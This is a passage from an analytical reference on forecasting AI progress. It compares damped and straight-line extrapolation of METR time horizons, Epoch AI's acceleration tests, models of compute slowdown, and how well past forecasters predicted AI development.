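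OpenAI's behaviour since the sell-off has been mixed. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI executives began discussing a lower capacity forecast for 2027 the day after the elections, but reached no decision. Less than two weeks later, Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026) reports, OpenAI agreed to take another 457 megawatts from the cloud company TensorWave. If OpenAI cut its forecast for the end of 2027 from 12 GW to 8 GW, the implied φ would drop from 0.87 to 0.74. The hyperscalers last gave guidance in late October, before the worst of the sell-off, so their year-end results will be the first real evidence of whether more expensive financing has changed their plans.

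## The record of AI capability trends

Growth in training compute slowed after 2018, but AI capabilities have since begun to improve faster. Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and it now doubles about every four. Since late 2024, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has also risen more than twice as fast as before. A forecast that extended either trend just before it sped up would have been too low, and a damped forecast would have been even lower.

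### The time horizon since 2019

The seven-month figure comes from the first version of METR's task set. In January 2026, METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on a larger set and kept the old estimates for the earliest ones (METR, 2026). The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days. But growth was much faster in the later years, so the estimated trend depends on when the forecaster starts measuring.

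The most capable model METR had measured by then was Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, with a time horizon of 320 minutes. Extending each trend from there for one year on the logarithmic scale gives:

| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Straight-line forecast, November 2026 | Damped forecast, φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 17 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 30 hours |
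| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 90 hours | about 70 hours |

METR published new measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about one 40-hour work week. The time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year.

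The result is about twice what the long-run straight line forecast, close to the forecast from the line fitted to data since 2023, and less than half the forecast from the line fitted to data since 2024. Damping would have improved only the forecast from the shortest record, where a few lucky or unlucky measurements can change the slope most. The choice of starting year changed the forecast almost fivefold, while damping changed it by less than a quarter.

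This comparison is rough because METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. If the true figure was near the top of that range, even the long-run trend would have reached 40 hours by November 2026. The case for faster growth therefore depends on the whole series of models, not this one pair.

### Limits of the task set

METR has struggled to find tasks hard enough for the newest models. The January update raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The new tasks also changed the results for models already measured. The time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Mainly because of such changes, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

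Within weeks, the larger set of tasks was barely hard enough to measure Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the model had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, METR can tell that its time horizon is long but not how long.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The update makes longer time horizons measurable, but it again changes the tasks used to measure the trend.

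Errors in the level of the time horizon matter less for the trend. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take, including people who tried a task and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting the failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, or about four months of progress at the current pace. The analysis could not test one bias that might affect the trend. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, it would underestimate how long those tasks take a typical professional.

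The scale may also exaggerate the acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI models than 2-minute tasks. The best models were crossing that range in 2023 and 2024, so a modest improvement could have produced a large jump in time horizon. This can't be the whole explanation, because the longest measured time horizon kept growing well beyond that range. It rose from 60 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) in February 2025 to 320 minutes in November, doubling about every 113 days.

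### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether capability growth had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark. It fitted eight curves to each, listed here from the slowest implied growth to the fastest:

| Curve | What happens to the slope |
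|---|---|
| One straight line | Stays constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Can change between the two groups, along with the level |
| Line with up to one bend | Can change once, at a fitted date |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises, at a fitted pace |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
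| Hyperbola | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

A steeper curve with more parameters can easily fit the past better without forecasting better, so Epoch AI scored the curves on data it had not used to fit them. For the ECI, it began with models released up to June 2024, fitted all eight curves and compared their predictions with the later scores. It then added the next observation and repeated these steps until it had used all the data. Epoch AI had chosen in advance to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead.

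It ran the test with only the record-setting models, with the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and with two daily versions of the series, so that a burst of releases would not be mistaken for faster progress. It also removed single observations, or blocks of them, to see whether a different curve would then have performed best. The broad conclusions held in all these checks.

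Three of the four measures had accelerated. Across those three, the best forecasts came from fitting one line to reasoning models and another to other models. The line for reasoning models showed an immediate jump in capability, then growth two to three times as fast as that of other models. Several of the steeper curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not say whether growth had moved to a new constant rate or was still speeding up.

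On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best forecasts. Models get only five attempts to submit working code for each problem and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* converts WeirdML scores into task lengths and finds that these doubled every 4.8 months, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to almost 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's time horizon has grown at a similar pace since 2023.

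Epoch AI did not test damping. The two curves that allow a change of slope could have bent downwards, but none of the eight lets growth fade further into the forecast. Even if one had, the six-month forecasts would have revealed little, because damping hardly changes a forecast over so short a period.

### Damping when a trend breaks upwards

The ECI provides a rough test over a longer period. Epoch AI puts growth at 6 points a year for models without reasoning and at 14 points a year for the best models since September 2024. Suppose a forecaster at that date had taken 6 points a year as the trend and looked two years ahead:

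| Forecast | Rise in the ECI over two years | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, ordinary scale | 12.0 points | 16.0 points |
| Damped, φ = 0.9 | 10.3 points | 17.7 points |
| Actual, at 14 points a year | 28 points | |

Damping made the forecast worse, as it always does when a rising trend gets steeper. But nine-tenths of the damped forecast's error came from missing the break in the trend, which the straight-line forecast also missed.

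The direction of the break is a more serious problem for damping. In McKenzie and Gardner's model, a new trend is as likely to point down as up, so its expected slope is zero. On the ECI, the new trend was more than twice as steep as the old one. If capability trends usually steepened when they broke, the best forecast would become steeper at longer horizons instead of flattening.

One break is very little evidence for such a rule, because nobody can estimate from a single case how often something similar will happen. The three measures that accelerated all did so around the arrival of reasoning models, so they reflect the same event. Epoch AI notes that developers made several changes within the same few months. They let models use more computing power to answer each question, and they relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that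 succeed.

A forecaster who regards reasoning models as a one-off could let ECI growth fade from 14 points a year towards the earlier 6. If 80% of the gap between the two rates remains after each year, the index rises by about 51 points in five years, compared with 70 if growth stays at 14. Ordinary damping with φ = 0.9 happens to give almost the same figure, 52.

*METR Time Horizons* gives a specific reason to expect such a slowdown. It estimates that the time horizon is growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of developers' compute. For example, suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of training compute and grows 50-fold a year, while the total grows fivefold. It would make up 10% of the total after one year and all of it after two, and could then grow no faster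 than the total. The period in which the essay predicts a slowdown has not ended, but the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports is still about tenfold growth a year.

### Tasks that a computer can check

The acceleration may also be limited to some fields. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in much of programming and mathematics. The three measures that Epoch AI found to be accelerating come mostly from those two fields, and Epoch AI warns that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

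METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI capability. METR's researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results show lower ability on these tasks, but one round of testing can't show how fast that ability is improving.

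Some evidence from inside the companies does concern the growth rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google with those implied by the models' ECI scores, all at 80% reliability. The implied time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If real-work and implied time horizons both doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would put real work only about a year and a half behind. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would imply. If that continues, forecasts of AI's usefulness at work should not extend the benchmark trend in full, though the evidence so far is four months of data from one company.

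Earlier evidence from other fields was more favourable to the trend. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covered tasks including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though the data for many of them were less reliable. METR reported similar exponential trends in time horizons, at very different levels.

### From compute growth to the time horizon

If growth in computing slows, capability should slow too, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated by how much. They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A:

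time horizon = F(A × C)

If better algorithms double A, a training run achieves as much as one with twice the compute would have before. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which use an amount of computing E:

yearly gain in A ∝ A^(1 − b) × E^λ

Here λ sets how much extra experiments help, and b sets how much harder new ideas become to find as the algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^b. That rate can stay constant only if E^λ and A^b grow equally fast. On the logarithmic scale, this means:

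growth of A = (λ ÷ b) × growth of E

A company that stops adding computing for experiments will therefore see its algorithms improve more and more slowly. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of research computing, the two parts combine into:

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ b) × growth of research compute

γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when A × C rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it is constant, because computing and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Halving the growth rate of computing then halves the growth rate of the time horizon. A slowdown in computing has such a large effect because it slows both the training runs and the research that makes them more efficient.

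They tested part of this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes trained with nearly the same methods, so A is fixed and only C varies. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families.

One shared slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute. The fit levelled off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because they had too little training data for their size. Correcting for that raised the share explained to 95%. Most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the result decisive. If the levelling off is real, γ falls as models grow, and growth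 in the time horizon would slow even if compute grew steadily.

The projection used OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its spending on computing up to 2030, and assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at the past rate. In that forecast, computing grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and then more slowly. AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 under the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years.

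A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones, because more of the growth needed to reach them happens after it begins. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 7 months until 2028 and every 14 months afterwards. A milestone two doublings past the 2028 level would arrive 14 months late, and one six doublings past it 42 months late. Someone who expects compute growth to slow on a known date should therefore extend the capability trend unchanged until about then and use a lower slope afterwards.

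### How the compute-slowdown projection has held up

OpenAI raised its spending plans during 2026, which would shorten the projected delays. In November, however, it discussed lowering its capacity forecast for 2027. The slowdown in the original forecast begins in about 2028, so the forecast's most important years are still to come.

The link between computing and the time horizon has already changed. In the data that Whitfill and colleagues used, the two grew at nearly the same rate. OpenAI's total computing grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and its research computing probably grew more slowly, since a larger share went to serving users. If that relationship had held, the time horizon would have grown no more than about fourfold a year. Instead, it has grown about sevenfold a year since 2023 by METR's January estimate, and about tenfold by the latest figures. Reasoning models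 are the obvious explanation, because a new kind of training can raise capability faster than growth in computing alone would.

The projected date for month-long tasks therefore looks outdated. One working month is about 167 hours, just over two doublings beyond a work week. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the best models would reach that length around the middle of 2027, before the projected slowdown starts. A slowdown could still delay much longer time horizons by years.

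The model also leaves out AI systems that do AI research. Whitfill and colleagues assume that only computing for experiments limits algorithmic progress, and say that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving its own software faster and faster without more computing. In an appendix they add researchers' work as a second input. The main result still holds if growth in that work slows along with growth in computing, which is plausible for human researchers because their salaries come from the same budget. But AI systems that do research could multiply even while spending on new chips stayed flat.

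Suppose that training compute and better algorithms each supply half of the growth in the time horizon, and that the growth rate of computing then halves:

| Algorithmic progress after the slowdown | Growth rate of the time horizon, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Slows in step with computing, as in the model | 50% |
| Continues at the old rate | 75% |
| Doubles because AI speeds up research | 125% |

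Some evidence now suggests that AI is speeding up research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates the speed-up on the ECI to October 2025, a year after the first reasoning models. If so, this would be a second upward break, which the compute-slowdown model can't produce.

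Outsiders can't check most of the evidence for this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment also covers only one company.

### Several curves through the same points

Even a perfect record of the past few years would not settle how AI capabilities will grow in the future. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's January data: a straight line on the logarithmic scale, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve that levels off. Its model, unlike METR's method, lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. All four curves fit about equally well.

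The straight line and the quadratic differ by only ten months on when AI will reach a one-month time horizon. The S-curve almost never reaches one month. For a 125-year horizon, which some forecasters use as a threshold for automating programming, the average dates are July 2032 for the straight line, June 2030 for the power law and December 2029 for the quadratic.

The power law comes closest to a direct test of damping, since it can bend either way. It bent upwards, which is evidence against a gradual slowdown in the data so far. But the S-curve fitted just as well, and a sudden break would not show up in earlier data. A METR researcher replied that measurements going back to 2019 should favour the straight line or a slight upward curve. Adding them still did not show which of the four curves fitted best, because none of them fitted a visible bend around 2024 well.

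The shape of the trend also depends on the measure. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always represents the same improvement, the way a degree always represents the same change in temperature. For example, if each doubling of the time horizon is harder than the last, improvement is speeding up even though the trend is straight on a logarithmic chart. A damping parameter fitted to one measure may therefore not suit another.

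The choice of scale can greatly affect the fitted trend. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the time horizon in minutes instead of its logarithm. On this scale, a five-minute error counts the same for a model with a two-second time horizon as for one with a two-hour horizon, so the latest models largely determine the curve. The S-curve fitted far better than METR's exponential and put the point of fastest growth at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

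An S-curve of this kind grows fastest at half its ceiling. The best models in mid-2025 had time horizons of roughly 100 minutes on the task set that Ge and colleagues used, so their curve implied a ceiling of only about 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which they did not include, scored 289 minutes on the same tasks, though with a very wide interval, and later models have scored far higher. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a firm forecast of their own, but their S-curve proved at least as fragile.

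In their other model, the trend comes from multiplying two S-curves, one for the basic abilities of language models and one for reasoning. The fitted curves grow fastest in November 2024 and June 2026, respectively. They prove that when the contributions of several technologies multiply in this way and the technologies mature one after another, total capability can keep growing steeply until the last one matures. The model's forecast falls below METR's exponential after about July 2026, but the reported measurements from November show no such slowdown yet.

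If Ge and colleagues are right about the cause, the trend will continue only as long as each new technique arrives before the gains from the last one run out. The damping parameter φ would then depend on how often breakthroughs as large as reasoning occur. The ECI data that Epoch AI tested begin in March 2022 and contain one clear example of such a breakthrough.

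## How people who forecast AI have done

People damp steep trends without being prompted, and most recorded forecasts of AI have been too low. Damping may have contributed, but a forecast can be too low for other reasons, and an undamped forecast from the same data might have been no better. A fair test of whether damping AI trends is a mistake compares each forecast with a straight line through the data available at the time.

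### Damping by eye

Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, ran three online experiments. Participants saw a chart of 50 past values, such as a company's sales, and clicked where they expected the next eight to fall. In the second experiment, the values followed a straight line on the ordinary scale with random noise added. Half of the charts had little noise and half had more. The results below come from 243 paid participants and give slopes in pixels per period:

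| True slope | Average forecast, little noise | Average forecast, more noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 1.20 |
| 1.4 | 1.77 | 1.87 |
| 5.4 | 4.95 | 4.53 |
| 6.2 | 5.42 | 4.89 |

People cut the steepest slope by 13% when there was little noise and by 21% when there was more. A damped trend with φ of about 0.97 or 0.95, respectively, would reach the same height after eight periods. But people's forecasts were roughly straight lines, so they reduced the slope at once rather than letting it fade. This is closer to the fixed cut in Theta than to a damped trend.

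Harvey and Reimers considered three explanations for damping. One is that people start from the last value and adjust too little for the trend. That would make every forecast too flat, but people made the shallowest lines too steep. Another is that people pull their forecasts towards the average of the charts they have just seen. There was some evidence for this, since with little noise, people forecast a slope of 3.8 as 3.34 when the other lines were shallower and as 3.68 when they were steeper. But in the third experiment, people still damped straight and accelerating series even though each person saw only one chart.

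Harvey and Reimers prefer to explain damping as adaptation. People expect a trend to behave like the trends they usually meet, and fast growth in nature and business mostly slows in the end. They cite Gardner and McKenzie's results as evidence that the habit is useful. They also describe a 1983 study in which Canadians and Israelis forecast food prices that were rising exponentially. The Israelis, who had lived through higher inflation, damped much less.

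If this is right, how well people damp a trend depends on how closely it resembles trends they have seen before. Hardly anyone has experience of a quantity that grows fivefold a year, so people will tend to damp forecasts of AI compute heavily, whether or not growth is about to slow.

### Training costs, as forecasters saw them in 2022

From June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 80 superforecasters, who have excellent records on world events, and 89 experts in fields related to catastrophic risk. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and the median expert expected $60 million (Hadshar, 2023, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*). Hadshar's companion analysis cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest run of 2023 had already cost about $60 million. A year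 of growth at the 3.5-fold rate would bring that to about $210 million in 2024, six times the superforecasters' figure.

The forecasters could have extended several different trends. One team observed that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years. Another calculated that OpenAI's 2018 trend would lead to $200 billion by 2023 or 2024. A newer estimate had compute doubling about every six months. If chip prices halved every 2.5 years, as the researcher Ajeya Cotra assumed, that meant roughly threefold yearly growth in spending. Starting from $10 million in mid-2022, the forecasts compare as follows:

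| Forecast for the end of 2024 | Cost of the largest run |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 trend, straight line on the logarithmic scale | $200 billion |
| Threefold yearly growth, straight line on the logarithmic scale | about $160 million |
| Threefold yearly growth, damped, φ = 0.9 | about $100 million |
| Experts | $60 million |
| Superforecasters | $35 million |
| No change | $10 million |
| Epoch AI's 2023 estimate plus a year of 3.5-fold growth | about $210 million |

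Relative to threefold growth, the superforecasters' figure implies a damping factor φ of about 0.62, and the experts' figure implies about 0.78. Extending threefold growth without damping would have been much more accurate than either forecast. But extending OpenAI's trend would have given a figure almost a thousand times too high. In 2022, the best-known straight-line trend in AI had recently failed, and recent costs looked flat. Someone who extended those flat costs would have forecast an even lower figure than the superforecasters did.

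Their longer forecasts are harder to defend. Hadshar calculates that they implied spending would double every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050, or grow about 9% a year. The largest training run would then cost about $300 million in 2050. If the cost grew 3.5-fold a year from Epoch AI's 2023 estimate, it would reach that level in about 15 months.

The teams' written reasons mix damping with doubts about AI itself. Hadshar quotes forecasters who cited cost-cutting at Meta and Google, a shortage of training text, and the possibility that researchers had only been showing off. Advocates of undamped forecasts want forecasters to look at the causes of growth. These forecasters did, but they concluded, just before spending took off, that those causes were weakening.

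Other errors had nothing to do with damping. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of how much computing a dollar buys was already outside the superforecasters' 90% range for 2024. Hadshar notes that some forecasters had used old data and so unknowingly predicted prices higher than those already available. The question was also about retail prices, while large companies pay less.

Forecasters damped the trend most clearly in a question about efficiency. The compute needed to match AlexNet at classifying images had fallen 44-fold in seven years. One team extended this trend on a logarithmic scale and projected a 382-fold reduction by 2024 and a 9,768-fold reduction by 2030. The median superforecaster expected the requirement to halve every 1.6 years from 2024 to 2030, compared with about every 1.3 years in the past, which cuts the growth rate by a fifth. One team gave the standard reason, that such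 high rates usually revert to the mean, though it added that the technology was still young. Soon after the tournament, Epoch AI estimated from historical data that the requirement was halving every nine months, which would make even the straight-line extrapolation too cautious.

### Benchmarks and climate technology

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the 38 tournament questions, out of 172, that have known answers. Four of them concerned AI benchmarks and competitions. The probabilities that forecasters had given to what actually happened were:

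| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four outcomes depended largely on how fast language models improved, so the four misses count for more than one observation but much less than four. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If the least likely outcome always brought the other three with it, the chance would be 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. For the AI experts, the same calculations give about 1 in 500 and 1 in 12. The chance implied by each group's forecasts lies somewhere between its two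 figures.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median was $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against medians of 0.32 and 0.60 million. These forecasters therefore did not damp everything. Their errors resemble the ones in Harvey and Reimers' charts, where people made steep lines too flat and flat lines too steep. (Solar forecasters had long erred the other way, by expecting too little growth.)

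Across all resolved questions, individual forecasters did not beat either a rule that extended the current trend or one that assumed no change. The group's median forecast was more accurate than individuals' forecasts but did not beat trend extrapolation. This is only weak support for extrapolating AI trends, because many of the questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly.

### Todd's scoring of the past 18 months

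In October, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, published a more recent comparison, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). It scores predictions by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders, the general public and Todd. Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public (Forecasting Research Institute, *Introducing LEAP*).

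| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
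| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

The superforecasters' revenue forecast was too low, but that alone doesn't show whether they damped the trend. The growth rates given earlier in this reference imply combined revenue of roughly $6 billion at the end of 2024 and $30 billion at the end of 2025. From there, growth at 2024's rate would have brought revenue to about $60 billion by the end of 2026, and growth at 2025's rate would have brought it to about $140 billion. The superforecasters predicted $90 billion, which is between these figures, so whether they damped depends on which year's growth they regarded as the trend.

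Todd says the benchmark forecasts were low because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number about halfway between the fast trend and a return to the old one. Suppose someone had used this method in March 2025 to forecast the time horizon 21 months ahead. The old trend, doubling every seven months, multiplies it by 8, and the fast trend, doubling every four months, multiplies it by 38. Halfway on the logarithmic scale is about 17. Because this forecast hedges between the two trends, it is too low by a factor of 2.2 if the fast trend lasts and too high by the same factor if it doesn't.

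The other reason is the choice of scale. A rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score has gone from 2% to 10% in a year. A straight line on the ordinary scale gives 18% a year later and 26% the year after. If the score follows an S-curve, as the ECI assumes, steady progress takes it to 38% and then 77%. Someone who forecast 26% would seem to have damped the trend heavily, but they would have extended it in full on an unsuitable scale.

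Some of the largest misses did not involve a trend. In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that its median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%, but reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. These forecasts were wrong about what AI could do. AI had solved none of these problems before then, so extrapolating from the number solved each year would have predicted zero, with or without damping.

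The results also depend on the period. Todd's 18 months begin shortly after AI capabilities started to improve faster, so almost any forecast that relied on older data was likely to be too low. Someone who had scored forecasts of training compute over the three years after OpenAI's 2018 estimate would have found them too high.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of the trend

A few prominent forecasters expected progress to speed up more than it did. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI surpasses humans during 2027. They considered that the most likely year, but their median dates were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At those rates, 12 months of progress in the scenario would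 take 16 to 18 months. However, the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought it plausible that the time horizon would reach eight hours by August 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning (Greenblatt, 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*). The best models had reached roughly 100 minutes by mid-2025. Extending the long-run doubling time of 210 days from February's horizon of about 60 minutes gives about 107 minutes for August, so the long-run trend was far more accurate than the eight-hour scenario. Greenblatt noted that progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but without any very large jump.

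Company leaders were also too optimistic, though by less than their critics thought. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may also be too high.

How accurate a forecast looks can also depend heavily on when someone scores it. In 2020 Cotra predicted a training run costing $1 billion by 2025, partly because that fitted OpenAI's trend. By 2023 the forecast seemed more than ten times too high, and Cotra had already become less confident in it after technology shares fell. But growth of 3.5 times a year from $60 million in 2023 gives about $740 million in 2025.

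### The disagreement in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has changed its forecasts several times this year. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, because new models had stayed on the fast trend (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). After two years, doubling every 4 months gives a time horizon about three times as long as doubling every 5.5 months. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed their dates only slightly (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

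The change in November was larger. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35–65%. Their main evidence is METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, from which they infer that AI itself has made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of their model.

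Even if progress only continues at its recent pace, their simplest model gives July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty. Their full model, with further acceleration, gives February 2027. These dates depend mainly on the recent speed-up being real and lasting. The evidence for that comes largely from one assessment of one company, so a forecaster could reasonably adjust the recent rate towards the older one and arrive at later dates.

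The group also accepts part of the case for damping. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, which would slow progress if nothing else changed. But they expect AI's own contribution to research to counteract this.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a median forecast of 2040 for full automation in a discussion with Kokotajlo published in late November (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They disagree most about the software-only singularity, a loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement without more chips. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a loop is weak and puts its chance at 10–20% over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. He thinks that companies are close to automating AI research and that weaknesses such as AI's need for enormous amounts of data would disappear quickly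 once they succeed.

Their positions imply that capability and compute may need different damping. If the loop works, φ for capability could exceed 1 for a time while φ for compute falls. If it doesn't, capability should slow when investment does. Erdil still expects rapid progress in the short term. He thinks that by next year AI will be able to beat any game sold on Steam, the main online shop for computer games, and fold laundry with a robot at about human speed. Rapid progress in 2027 would therefore fit both views, unless AI reached the point of doing the research alone.

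Past accuracy may not help readers decide whom to believe either. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks, including those from AI.
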